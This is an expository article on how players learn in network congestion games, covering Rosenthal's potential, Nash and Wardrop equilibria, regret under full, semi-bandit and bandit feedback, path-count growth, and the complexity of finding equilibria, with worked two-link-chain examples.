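# Learning in network congestion games: the exponential number of paths, convergence results, and choosing one edge at a time

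## Routing games and players who learn

Congestion games are game-theory models of situations in which people share resources that become slower or more expensive as more people use them. The standard example is drivers choosing roads, and another is traffic in a communication network. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that each has an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The existence of an equilibrium doesn't explain how players would reach it. Drivers mostly find their routes by trying some, remembering how long they took and adjusting, and many papers study whether players who behave this way reach an equilibrium and how long it takes. Learning is harder on a road network because the number of routes between two points can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

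### The game

A congestion game has $n$ players and a finite set $E$ of $m$ resources. Each player picks a strategy, which is a subset of the resources, from a list of permitted subsets. The load $\ell_e$ of a resource $e$ is the number of players whose subset contains it. A cost function $c_e$ gives the cost that every user of $e$ pays at each load, and it never falls as the load rises. If player $i$ picks the subset $p_i$, that player's cost is the sum over the resources in it:

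$$C_i(p_1,\dots,p_n)=\sum_{e\in p_i} c_e(\ell_e).$$

Only the number of other users matters, not who they are.

In a network congestion game, the resources are the edges of a directed graph. Player $i$ has a source and a destination, and the permitted subsets are the paths from one to the other. The game is symmetric if all players have the same source and destination.

When one player changes route, some of the other players can be hurt and the rest helped. *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) gives a small example. Players A, B and C travel from S to T through a network with two intermediate nodes, X and Y. Suppose A goes S–X–Y–T, B goes S–X–T and C goes S–Y–T. Then A and B share the first edge, A and C share the last one, and the three costs are 9, 5 and 9. C can lower its cost to 8 by joining B on S–X–T. That move would raise B's cost from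 5 to 8 and lower A's from 9 to 7, since A would then have the edge from Y to T alone.

These players are atomic, meaning that there are finitely many of them and each has a non-negligible effect on congestion. Transport planners more often use the non-atomic version, with a continuum of travellers whose individual effects are negligible. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, formulate it as a flow problem. A given amount of traffic must get from each origin to its destination, and it can divide among the routes in any proportions. The load on an edge is the total traffic on the routes that use it.

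### Equilibrium

A player who settles on one path plays a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over paths, from which the player draws a path independently of everyone else, and costs then become expected costs. Write $\pi_i$ for player $i$'s mixed strategy and $\pi_{-i}$ for the strategies of all the others. The profile is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative $\pi_i'$,

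$$C_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\le C_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})+\varepsilon.$$

No player can then save more than $\varepsilon$ by switching alone. With $\varepsilon=0$ this is a Nash equilibrium, which is pure if every player uses a single path.

The non-atomic counterpart, the Wardrop equilibrium, takes its name from Wardrop's 1952 paper *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, which proposed two criteria for predicting how traffic would spread over alternative routes after a road improvement. Under the first, all routes in use take equally long, and a single vehicle would take longer on any unused one. Under the second, the average journey time is as small as possible. Wardrop considered the second more efficient but thought the first more likely in practice, since traffic should settle where no driver gains by changing route. A Wardrop equilibrium is a flow that meets a slightly weaker modern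 form of the first criterion, in which every route in use costs no more than any alternative. Correa and Stier-Moses add that if edge costs strictly increase with load, the traffic on each edge is the same in every Wardrop equilibrium, although the split among whole routes may differ.

### The two-link chain

A network has $k$ stages in a row, and in each stage two parallel links lead from one node to the next. Three players travel from the first node to the last. Each player on an upper link has a delay equal to the number of players using that link, while the delay on a lower link is always 2.5. With two stages there are four paths, since each player chooses upper or lower twice.

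Suppose that in each stage two players take the upper link and one takes the lower. Each upper user has a cost of 2 and would have a cost of 2.5 on the lower link. The lower user has a cost of 2.5 and would have a cost of 3 as the third user of the upper link. No player gains by changing one link, and because the stage costs add up, no player gains by changing both, so this is a pure Nash equilibrium. No other division of the players is an equilibrium, because with three on the upper link each of them would do better by switching, and with one or none there a lower user would do better by switching.

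In equilibrium, one player takes the lower link in each stage. It can be any of the three, so there are nine pure equilibria. The players' costs are 4, 4 and 5 if the same player takes the lower link in both stages, and 4, 4.5 and 4.5 if two different players do. The total is 13 in both cases. It would fall to 12 if only one player took the upper link in each stage, but then either player on the lower link could reduce their own cost by switching.

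The game also has mixed equilibria. In one, every player takes the upper link with probability 3/4 in each stage. A player on the upper link then meets 1.5 others on average and has an expected cost of 2.5, the same as on the lower link, so no player gains by switching. Each player's expected cost over the two stages is 5, which equals the highest cost any player has in any pure equilibrium.

In the non-atomic version of the chain, three units of divisible traffic replace the three players. At the Wardrop equilibrium, 2.5 units use the upper link and half a unit uses the lower, and the cost per stage is 2.5 for all traffic. In the atomic game, the costs in a stage can stay unequal, at 2 and 2.5, because a player who moved to the upper link would raise its cost. That effect shrinks as the players get smaller. With 300 players who each add a hundredth to the load, a pure equilibrium has 249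 or 250 of them on the upper link, at a cost of 2.49 or 2.5 each. Correa and Stier-Moses cite a general theorem by Haurie and Marcotte on Nash equilibria that approach a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows.

### Repeated play

Players learn by playing the game repeatedly. In each round, every player draws a path from their current mixed strategy. They all travel at once, and each incurs the cost of their path and observes something about the outcome. A learning rule turns everything a player has observed so far into their mixed strategy for the next round. The simplest rules keep a score for each path and shift probability towards the paths that have done well.

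How much a player can learn from a round depends on the feedback. Dadi, Panageas and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, distinguish three kinds. Take a round of the two-stage chain at equilibrium, and a player who went up in the first stage and down in the second:

| Feedback | What it covers | What this player sees |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The cost of every edge | 2 and 2.5 in the first stage, 2 and 2.5 in the second |
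| Semi-bandit | The cost of each edge the player used | 2 for the first link, 2.5 for the second |
| Bandit | Only the total cost of the path | 4.5 |

Semi-bandit feedback is the natural model of a driver who knows how slow each stretch of today's route was but nothing about other roads. ("Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, because a gambler sees the payout only of the machine they played.) In *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022) use a navigation app to illustrate the difference that information makes. An online app with data on everyone's delays could compute an equilibrium and assign routes, while an offline copy on each phone has data only from its own user's trips.

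The usual yardstick for a single learner is regret: what the player paid over $T$ rounds, minus what the best single path, kept up throughout, would have cost. Let $d^t_{i,e}$ be the cost that player $i$ would pay on edge $e$ in round $t$, given what the others did. Then

$$R_i(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{e\in p_i^t} d^t_{i,e}\;-\;\min_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{e\in p} d^t_{i,e}.$$

A learning rule is "no-regret" if, whatever the other players do, $R_i(T)/T$ tends to zero or below. The name is slightly misleading, since total regret may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than $T$. Regret also compares the player's delay only with that of fixed paths, so a player with no regret might still have had far less delay by taking different paths on different days.

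*Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) defines $d^t_{i,e}$ so that the player counts among the users of every edge in the comparison, including edges the player did not take. On the chain, this determines whether a player at equilibrium has regret. A player who takes the lower link in both stages at equilibrium has a total cost of 5 per round and sees two upper links with a cost of 2 each. Measured against those observed costs, the player appears to lose 1 in every round. But if the player had joined the upper links, they would have cost 3 each, for a total of 6. With the player counted, the best fixed path is the one the player already uses, and the regret is zero, as it should be at an equilibrium.

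Regret concerns one player. The distance of a whole profile from equilibrium is measured by the largest deviation gain, which is the most that any player could save by switching paths while the others keep theirs. A profile is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium exactly when this gain is at most $\varepsilon$. Cui and colleagues call the sum of these gains over all rounds "Nash regret". Ordinary regret uses the same comparison path for all $T$ rounds, whereas Nash regret allows a new best reply in every round and is therefore much harder to keep small.

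A claim that learning converges can mean several things. In last-iterate convergence, the strategies in round $t$ approach equilibrium as $t$ grows. In time-average convergence, only the average of each player's strategies over the rounds so far has to approach equilibrium, which can happen while play stays far from it. Suppose the three players on the chain all go up in both stages for three rounds, all go down in both stages in the fourth, and repeat this forever. On average each uses the upper links three quarters of the time, which is the mixed equilibrium described earlier. Yet in the first three rounds everyone pays 6 and could have paid 5 by going down alone, and in the fourth everyone pays 5 and could have paid 2 by going up alone. Every player also accumulates a regret of 3 in each four-round cycle.

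Many results in this field fall between these two notions. In *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023) bound the deviation gain averaged over the rounds. They use the customary label "best-iterate convergence", though they grant that it is not very descriptive. If the average gain is small, most rounds are close to equilibrium, and a round picked at random probably is too. The bound does not identify the rounds that are far from equilibrium, and the latest round may be one of them. As Michou and colleagues point out, the bound also does not carry over directly to the averaged strategies, which in a congestion game may be far from equilibrium even when the average gain is small.

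Traffic can keep fluctuating even when the last iterate converges. If the limit is a mixed equilibrium, the players' probabilities settle, but the players still draw their paths at random in every round. At the mixed equilibrium of the chain, all three players use the upper link of a given stage in 27 of every 64 rounds on average, and each then has a delay of 3.

### Existence, computation and learning

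The existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that anyone can compute it, or that learners will reach it even if someone can.

Proving that equilibria exist is the easy part. Rosenthal showed that atomic games have equilibria even in pure strategies. His proof uses a potential, a function of all players' strategies. When any single player deviates, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's cost. Wardrop equilibria also exist under mild conditions on the cost functions.

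How hard it is to compute an equilibrium depends on the version of the game. A Wardrop equilibrium with the cost functions above is the solution of a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. For atomic players, Fabrikant and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for a pure equilibrium when everyone has the same source and destination, as on the chain. When sources and destinations differ, they proved the problem complete for PLS, the class of local search problems in which each improvement is easy to find but reaching a local optimum may take an enormous number of them. For two decades nobody knew whether allowing mixed strategies made the problem easier. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved that finding an exact Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, is complete for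 CLS, a subclass of PLS for which completeness is still strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists. This holds even when the cost of every edge is proportional to its load.

Their theorem also limits what learning can do. If an efficiently computable rule brought players to an exact equilibrium of every network within polynomially many rounds, a computer could simulate the players and solve a CLS-complete problem in polynomial time. This argument does not apply to approximate equilibria. The learners of Panageas and colleagues come within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of players, the number of edges and $1/\varepsilon$. The bound grows like $1/\varepsilon^5$, so the method is fast for a fixed tolerance but no use for finding an exact equilibrium.

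An easy computation, however, may be of no use to learners. The algorithm for players with a common source and destination needs the whole map and every cost function, and a driver with semi-bandit feedback has neither. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the same distinction between planning, where the model is known, and learning, where the players have only sampled experience. Garrido-Merchán regards mixing up the two as the most common source of confusion in the area. The learning rule can also prevent convergence. Michou and colleagues cite a proof that one standard rule can cycle or become chaotic in a congestion game with only two players, even when both have full feedback.

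## How the number of paths grows, and what that costs a learner

The number of paths in a network can grow exponentially with the number of edges, but it doesn't always. Each path that never revisits a node uses a different set of edges, so a network with $m$ edges has at most $2^m$ such paths. How close the number comes to that limit depends on how the edges are connected.

If $m$ links all run directly from the source to the destination, each link is a path, so there are $m$ paths. In the two-link chain, each stage adds two links and doubles the number of paths, so a chain with $k$ stages has $2k$ links and $2^k$ paths. A chain with 30 stages has 60 links and 1,073,741,824 paths.

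Street grids are less extreme, at least if travellers take only shortest routes. A grid of 10 by 10 squares has 220 edges. A shortest route between opposite corners uses 20 of them, ten eastward and ten northward in any order, so there are $\binom{20}{10}=184{,}756$ such routes. A grid of 20 by 20 squares has 840 edges and about 138 billion shortest routes. With $L$ squares along each side, there are $2L(L+1)$ edges and $\binom{2L}{L}$ shortest routes, or roughly $4^L/\sqrt{\pi L}$. The number of routes therefore grows exponentially in $L$, which is only about the square root of half the number of edges.

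If every street is one-way, leading east or north, every path is a shortest path. Two-way streets allow far more paths. Bousquet-Mélou, Guttmann and Jensen, in *Self-avoiding walks crossing a square*, derive a formula for the number of paths that are two edges longer than the shortest, which gives 2,519,400 such paths in the 10 by 10 grid. They also used a computer to count every corner-to-corner path in the same grid that never returns to a node, and found about $1.57\times10^{24}$. Guttmann and Jensen (2022), in *Self-avoiding walks and polygons crossing a domain on the square and hexagonal lattices*, estimate that this number grows like $1.7445^{L^2}$. Since $L^2$ is about half the number of edges, this count is exponential in the number of edges.

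| Network | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 60 parallel links | 60 | 60 |
| Two-link chain, 30 stages | 60 | about $1.07\times10^{9}$ |
| 10 by 10 grid, shortest routes | 220 | 184,756 |
| 10 by 10 grid, any non-repeating path | 220 | about $1.57\times10^{24}$ |
| 20 by 20 grid, shortest routes | 840 | about $1.38\times10^{11}$ |
| 20 by 20 grid, any non-repeating path | 840 | about $4\times10^{96}$ |

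(The last entry comes from Guttmann and Jensen's fitted formula, which is within one per cent of the exact count for the 10 by 10 grid.) Most of these non-repeating paths would be absurdly long journeys, since their average length grows with the area of the grid rather than its side length. But they are still strategies in the game unless somebody rules them out.

Even counting paths can be hard. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the non-repeating paths between two nodes of a general graph is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Bousquet-Mélou and colleagues needed ten runs of about 72 hours on eight processors to count the paths for the 19 by 19 grid. A single pass over the edges is enough on a directed acyclic graph (DAG), where no walk along the edges returns to its start. *Counting approximately-shortest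 paths in directed acyclic graphs* (2013) describes the method, which visits the nodes in order and gives each the sum of its predecessors' counts. On the chain, this method doubles the count 30 times.

Counting becomes hard again when we count only the paths up to a given length. The same paper proves that this problem is #P-complete even on a DAG, using a chain of stages with two parallel links each. We can therefore conclude little from the number of paths until we specify what a learner has to do with them.

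### Memory and computing time

If a player treats the paths as a list of unrelated options, a long list can require more memory, more computing time in each round, and more rounds of experience. It also increases the number of joint profiles (combinations of one path per player), which matters if anyone has to consider all the players together. People often treat these four burdens as one, but they grow at different rates, and a learner can avoid some of them.

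Multiplicative weights, a common learning rule, multiplies the probability of every option after each round by a factor that falls with that option's cost, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. On the 30-stage chain, a player who applies this rule path by path has to store $2^{30}$ probabilities, which fill 8.6 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The shortest routes of the 20 by 20 grid would fill 1.1 terabytes. Ten more stages would multiply the chain's requirement by 1,024. Updating every probability on the 30-stage chain also takes over a billion multiplications per round.

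Both burdens come from keeping a separate total for each path, which the game does not require. Because a path's cost is the sum of its edge costs, the billion path totals can be computed from the 60 running totals for the links. *The on-line shortest path problem under partial monitoring* (György, Linder and colleagues, 2007) cites several methods that use this fact to keep memory and computing time proportional to the number of edges. A later section describes how they work.

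### Rounds of experience

A fast computer with unlimited memory would still have to wait for experience. How long it waits depends on the feedback.

Suppose there are $N$ paths of at most $K$ edges each, and every edge costs between 0 and 1. For a player with full feedback who uses multiplicative weights, György and colleagues give the following limit on the average regret over $T$ rounds, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ whatever the other players do:

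$$\frac{R(T)}{T}\le K\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T}}\right).$$

The number of paths $N$ appears only inside a logarithm, which is itself under a square root. Since $N$ is at most $2^m$, $\ln N$ is at most $0.69m$. So when the player has full feedback, an exponential number of paths does not make the required number of rounds exponential.

They also give a limit for a standard bandit rule, due to Peter Auer and colleagues, when a player applies it to whole paths. The player now has bandit feedback and treats each total as evidence about the chosen path alone:

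$$\frac{R(T)}{T}\le \frac{11K}{2}\sqrt{\frac{N\ln(N/\delta)}{T}}+\frac{K\ln N}{2T}.$$

Here $N$ also appears outside the logarithm, so the average regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of paths. Because it falls only with the square root of $T$, the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret grows roughly in proportion to $N$.

The chain shows how far apart the two formulas are. With three players no link costs more than 3, so dividing all costs by 3 puts them on the right scale. Let the player accept an average regret of a tenth of the highest possible path cost. That is a generous tolerance, since on 30 stages it amounts to 9 units of delay per trip out of a possible 90. With $\delta$ at one per cent, the formulas guarantee it after this many rounds:

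| | 1 stage, 2 paths | 30 stages, $2^{30}$ paths |
|---|---|---|
| Full feedback, multiplicative weights | about 440 | about 2,250 |
| Bandit feedback, standard rule | about 32,000 | about 82 trillion |

With full feedback, learning takes five times as long with a billion paths as with two. A commuter choosing among a billion paths would need about six years of daily trips with full feedback, and over 200 billion years with the bandit rule.

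The length of the paths can matter more than their number. In the 10 by 10 grid, suppose each edge costs at most 1 and the player tolerates an average regret of 2. The full-feedback formula gives about 1,600 rounds if only shortest routes count as strategies, and about 166,000 if all non-repeating paths do. The extra paths multiply $N$ by more than $10^{18}$, which accounts for only a factor of three in the number of rounds. The remaining factor of 36 arises because the longest permitted path has 120 edges instead of 20.

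These formulas are upper limits, so a large value does not prove that learning must be slow. But when the options are unrelated, something like the bandit figure is unavoidable. If one of a billion options is good and the rest are bad, a player who observes only the chosen option will on average try half a billion before finding the good one.

On the chain, a driver can learn a path's delay without taking that path, because every link belongs to half of all the paths. A driver with semi-bandit feedback can observe every link in the network by taking all the upper links one day and all the lower links the next. Even a driver who sees only totals could work out every path's delay in 31 trips if the delays stayed the same, by taking all the upper links once and then changing a single stage on each later trip. Delays change when the other players are learning too, so these trips are not a learning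 rule, but they do show that the dependence on $N$ comes from ignoring the edges that paths share. György and colleagues' own rule uses the shared edges, and its regret under semi-bandit feedback depends only polynomially on the number of edges.

### Joint profiles

If each of $n$ players has $N$ paths, there are $N^n$ joint profiles. Three players on the 30-stage chain have $2^{90}$, or about $1.2\times10^{27}$.

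This number can be large even when each player has few routes. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) consider ten automated cars with two routes each, which gives 1,024 profiles. They wanted each car's reward to reflect the delay it caused to others, which they measured by rerunning a traffic simulation without that car. Doing this for every car in every profile would take 10,240 extra runs.

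A player who learns only from their own costs never has to list the profiles, and writing down the game doesn't require such a list either. In a general game with three players and $2^{30}$ strategies each, a table of one player's costs has $2^{90}$ entries. A congestion game needs only one number per link for each possible load, which is 180 numbers for the 30-stage chain.

### A best response is a shortest path

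A player can easily find a best reply to the others, even with a billion strategies to choose from. If the other players' paths are fixed and $x_e$ of them use edge $e$, the player's cost on that edge would be $c_e(x_e+1)$. When this cost is treated as the edge's length, the cost of any path is its total length. A best reply is then a shortest path, which standard algorithms find quickly without listing the alternatives. On the 30-stage chain, the player compares the two links in each stage and finds the best of a billion paths in 30 comparisons.

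The same method works when the other players use mixed strategies, with each edge's expected cost as its length, because the expected cost of a path is the sum of the expected costs of its edges. At the mixed equilibrium of the chain, every link has length 2.5, so every path is a best reply.

Anyone who knows the cost functions and every player's strategy can therefore test for equilibrium with one shortest-path computation per player. These computations also give the largest gain any player could get by deviating, and so the exact distance from equilibrium. Regret is just as easy to evaluate afterwards, because the best fixed path in hindsight is the shortest path when each edge's length is its total cost over all rounds, with the player counted among its users.

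So a huge strategy set does not by itself make a game hard to play well. But the computation needs the length of every edge, including edges the player has never used, and a driver with bandit or semi-bandit feedback doesn't have all of those lengths. The computation also finds a best reply only if the other players keep their strategies fixed. If all three players on the chain start on the lower links and then reply at the same time, all three move to the upper links, and each has a cost of 3 per stage instead of 2.5. Finding strategies that are best replies to one another can be hard in general, as the next section explains.

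### Short lists of paths

Many simulation studies avoid this problem by giving each driver a few paths in advance. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary. An algorithm generated three paths for each of the four combinations of two origins and two destinations. These twelve paths stayed the same for 6,000 simulated days, during which automated cars that learned by trial and reward replaced about a third of the drivers. The algorithm produced clearly different paths but did not guarantee the best ones. For one combination, the three paths take 0.78, 2.36 and 2.95 minutes on empty roads, so the two slower ones make sense only in heavy congestion.

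The same group built this approach into a general simulation tool, *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), in which each driver picks one route a day from a generated list and keeps to it until arrival. Their benchmark for learning algorithms, *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), covers 29 real road networks and gives every driver four routes in all the reported experiments. The team dropped trips for which the generator could not find four routes, so the length of the list also affects who travels.

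Transport planners use longer lists, on much larger networks. *Spectral analysis of the logit mapping and implications for stochastic user equilibrium algorithms* (Bagchi and Boyles, 2026) computes equilibria for travellers who misjudge travel costs at random. It uses lists of up to 20 paths for each pair of origin and destination on small and medium networks, and up to five for Philadelphia and the Chicago region. The Chicago network has 39,018 links and 2.3 million pairs with traffic between them, so even a limit of five paths per pair left 11.2 million paths. A matrix with a row and a column for every path would have over $10^{14}$ entries, so Bagchi and Boyles designed their algorithm to avoid building one. The listed paths also overlap, so 20 of them offer less variety than 20 separate paths would. In the Anaheim network, two paths for the same pair have in common, on average, about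 46 per cent of the links that either one uses.

There are good reasons to use a short list of paths. Real drivers don't consider a billion routes, and if commuters in a town know only three ways to work, a game with those three paths describes them better than the full game would. Using the same list also lets researchers compare learning algorithms on equal terms.

But a short list of routes does not make learning easy. In the URB experiments, Akman and colleagues let human drivers settle into their routes, turned 40 per cent of them into automated cars, and trained the cars for 6,000 simulated days with each of four standard learning algorithms. In Saint-Arnoult, the smallest of the three networks, one algorithm brought the cars' average travel time below the earlier human average in two runs out of three. In Provins and Ingolstadt, none of the four did so in any run. In all three networks,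 always sending every automated car along the route that is fastest on empty roads gave those cars shorter trips than any of the algorithms did. Each car had only four routes, so the number of paths can hardly explain these failures. They may instead result from the number of joint choices, which is more than $10^{53}$ for about 89 automated cars, and from each car having to learn while the others are changing their behaviour.

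An equilibrium on the lists is also a weaker result than an equilibrium of the road network. The game on the lists is still a congestion game, since each strategy is a set of edges, so it has a pure equilibrium by Rosenthal's theorem. At that equilibrium no player gains by switching to another path on their list, but a path outside the list may be better.

Suppose that each player on the 30-stage chain has a list of two paths. Path A takes the upper link in odd stages and the lower link in even ones, and path B does the opposite. Two players take A and one takes B. Each player on A has a cost of 67.5, which would be the same on B. The player on B has a cost of 52.5, which would rise to 82.5 on A. No player gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium when players are restricted to their lists. In the full network, however, either player on A could reduce their cost to 60 by taking the upper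 link in every stage. A different list of two paths can avoid this problem. If the listed paths are all-upper and all-lower, two players on the first and one on the second are at an equilibrium of the full game.

The shortest-path computation can distinguish these cases. Once play has settled on the lists, researchers compute each player's best reply in the whole network. If no reply is faster than the path the player already uses, the profile is an equilibrium of the full game, however short the lists were. Otherwise the computation finds a missing path, which researchers can add before letting the players learn again. This check requires the delays after play has settled, which are unknown when the lists are drawn up. Settled players also may not have reached an equilibrium even on their lists. In the RouteRL simulations the human drivers' choices stabilise, but Akman and colleagues acknowledge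 that they do not necessarily stabilise at an equilibrium.

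## A potential function and players who improve one at a time

If drivers change routes one at a time, and only when the new route is faster, they must eventually stop at a pure Nash equilibrium. This follows from the function that Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, used to prove that every congestion game has such an equilibrium, but it is harder to determine how long the process takes.

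### Rosenthal's potential

For each edge, add up its cost at load 1, at load 2 and so on up to its current load. The sum over all edges is the potential of the profile $p$:

$$\Phi(p)=\sum_{e\in E}\;\sum_{j=1}^{\ell_e} c_e(j).$$

An edge with three users contributes $c_e(1)+c_e(2)+c_e(3)$, and an empty edge contributes nothing.

Fabrikant and colleagues give a short proof that this function tracks every player's own cost. Suppose the players enter the network one at a time. Each player is assigned, for every edge on their path, the edge's cost at the load when they arrive, counting themselves. These assigned costs stay fixed when others join later. On an edge with three users they are $c_e(1)$, $c_e(2)$ and $c_e(3)$, whoever came first, so the total over all edges is $\Phi(p)$ for any order of entry.

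Now let player $i$ enter last. The last player pays $c_e(\ell_e)$ on each edge, which is that player's real cost in the game. Taking $i$ out of the network therefore lowers the potential by exactly $C_i(p_i,p_{-i})$, and putting $i$ back on another path $p_i'$ raises it by exactly $C_i(p_i',p_{-i})$. Hence

$$\Phi(p_i',p_{-i})-\Phi(p_i,p_{-i})=C_i(p_i',p_{-i})-C_i(p_i,p_{-i}).$$

The proof never uses the assumption that costs rise with load, so it also covers resources that become cheaper when people share them.

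Suppose players A, B and C all start on the upper links of the two-stage chain. Each stage contributes $1+2+3=6$ to the potential, so the potential is 12.

| Move | Mover's cost | Potential afterwards | Sum of all three costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 12 | 18 |
| A goes down in the first stage | 6 to 5.5 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| B goes down in the second stage | 5 to 4.5 | 11 | 13 |

Each mover saves 0.5, and the potential falls by 0.5 each time. After the second move nobody can save anything.

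When a player switches paths, the potential changes by the change in that player's own cost, whatever happens to the other players' costs, so a lower potential doesn't always mean that traffic flows better. With one player on the upper link in each stage, the sum of costs is 12, the lowest possible, and the potential is also 12. A player on a lower link can save 0.5 by moving to the upper link. After one such move in each stage, the potential has fallen to 11 but the sum of costs has risen to 13. In the network of Fabrikant and colleagues from the first section, C's switch to S–X–T lowers the potential from 18 to 17 and leaves the sum of costs at 23.

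Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory of potential games in 1996. They also proved a converse: every finite game with a potential that changes by exactly as much as the deviating player's cost is equivalent to a congestion game (recalled in Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2025, *Minimizing Rosenthal’s Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*). Fabrikant and colleagues point out that improvement must stop even without this exact match, as long as the potential falls, by any amount, whenever a player gains by moving. Many more games have such a potential.

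### Why improvement stops

When players change paths one at a time, and each change lowers the mover's cost, the potential falls with every change, so no profile can occur twice. There are finitely many profiles, so the sequence must end, and it can end only at a profile where no single player can improve, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. The fact that every such sequence ends is called the finite improvement property. It holds whatever order the players move in, and whether the mover picks the best path or just a better one.

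The argument has four premises, and each of them does some work.

*Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) bounds the length of an improvement sequence by the number of strategy profiles when the strategy sets are finite. With infinite strategy sets, players can keep improving forever. For example, a player who chooses any number between 0 and 1 and pays that number can always lower the payment by halving it. The existence of an equilibrium then has to follow from other conditions, such as compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs.

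The potential is guaranteed to fall only when players improve one at a time. If all three players on the upper links of the two-stage chain switch to the lower links together, the potential rises from 12 to 15, and if they then all switch back, it returns to 12. The next section covers simultaneous moves.

The potential assumes that players have equal weight. Suppose a lorry counts as two units of load and a car as one, on a road whose cost equals its load. If the lorry enters first, its cost is 2 and the car's is 3. If the car enters first, its cost is 1 and the lorry's is 3. These costs add up to 5 in one order and 4 in the other, so the potential is no longer well defined. Multiplying each cost by the vehicle's weight fixes this, because both orders then give 7. The same fix works whenever the road's cost is a constant plus a multiple of the load, and improvement must then still stop.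 It fails when the road's cost is the square of the load, because the weighted costs add up to 17 if the lorry enters first and 19 if the car does.

With general costs, a game with unequal players may have no pure equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* proves that deciding whether such a network game has one is strongly NP-hard, meaning NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. Where the repair works, finding an exact equilibrium can still be difficult, but Fotakis, Kandiros and colleagues, in *Node Max-Cut and Computing Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games*, cite a polynomial-time method for finding profiles in which no player can cut their cost by more than a constant factor.

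Players who improve one at a time may never stop switching if costs are not common to all users. Suppose two travellers use the two-stage chain. The first can take both upper links or both lower links, and the second must take one of each, so they always share exactly one link. Suppose also that sharing a link delays the first traveller only in the first stage and the second traveller only in the second stage. When they share a link in the first stage, the first traveller switches, and they then share one in the second stage. The second traveller then switches, and they share one in the first stage again. One of them can always improve by switching, so the sequence never ends and there is no pure equilibrium.

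Restricting players' routes does not cause this. In *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Network Congestion Games*, Ackermann and Skopalik study networks where trucks may not use narrow roads or slow vehicles may not use the freeway. If everyone allowed on a road has the same delay on it, these bans only remove paths from some players' options, and Rosenthal's proof still holds.

Real drivers also make mistakes. In logit dynamics, a standard model of this, one randomly chosen player at a time picks a new strategy at random, favouring those with lower cost. *Sampling from the Gibbs Distribution in Congestion Games* explains that in the long run each profile occurs with probability proportional to $e^{-T\Phi(p)}$, where a large $T$ means few mistakes. The nine pure equilibria of the two-stage chain all have potential 11, so they would be equally likely. But it may take very many steps to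 get close to these probabilities. With two players and two links that cost 0 with one user and $\varphi$ with two, moving from one equilibrium to the other takes a number of steps of order $e^{T\varphi}$, because one player first has to make the mistake of joining the other's link, which raises their cost from 0 to $\varphi$.

### How many moves it takes

The number of profiles is a poor guide to how long the process takes. Three players on a chain with 30 stages have about $10^{27}$ profiles, but every improvement lowers the potential by at least 0.5, and the potential of each stage is always between 5.5 and 7.5. So there can be at most 120 improvements, an average of four per stage. If everyone starts on the upper links and the first mover picks a best reply, that player switches to the lower link in all 30 stages. This single move lowers the potential from 180 to 165 and leads to an equilibrium.

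More generally, if all costs are whole numbers no larger than $c_{\max}$, the potential starts at no more than $n\,m\,c_{\max}$ and falls by at least 1 per move, so there are at most $n\,m\,c_{\max}$ moves. This bound is good when the costs are small. But a cost with 100 binary digits can be as large as $10^{30}$, and a short description of a network can contain many such numbers. If each move lowers the potential only slightly, the number of moves may then be enormous.

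Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the class PLS (polynomial local search) in 1988 to study whether a local minimum can be found without taking every improving step. Each problem in PLS has a set of candidate solutions, and each solution has a cost and a set of neighbours. Fast algorithms must exist to produce a starting solution, to compute the cost of any solution, and to find a lower-cost neighbour or certify that there is none. The task is to find a solution with no lower-cost neighbour. Finding a pure equilibrium of a network congestion game is a problem of this kind. The solutions are the profiles, the cost is the potential, and the neighbours of a profile are those that one player can reach alone. A shortest-path computation finds a lower-cost neighbour if there is one.

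Every problem in the class PLS reduces to a PLS-complete problem, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class. No such algorithm is known. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete when players have different sources and destinations, but their proof, which starts from a satisfiability problem, is very intricate. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, gave a simpler proof that starts from a graph-cutting problem.

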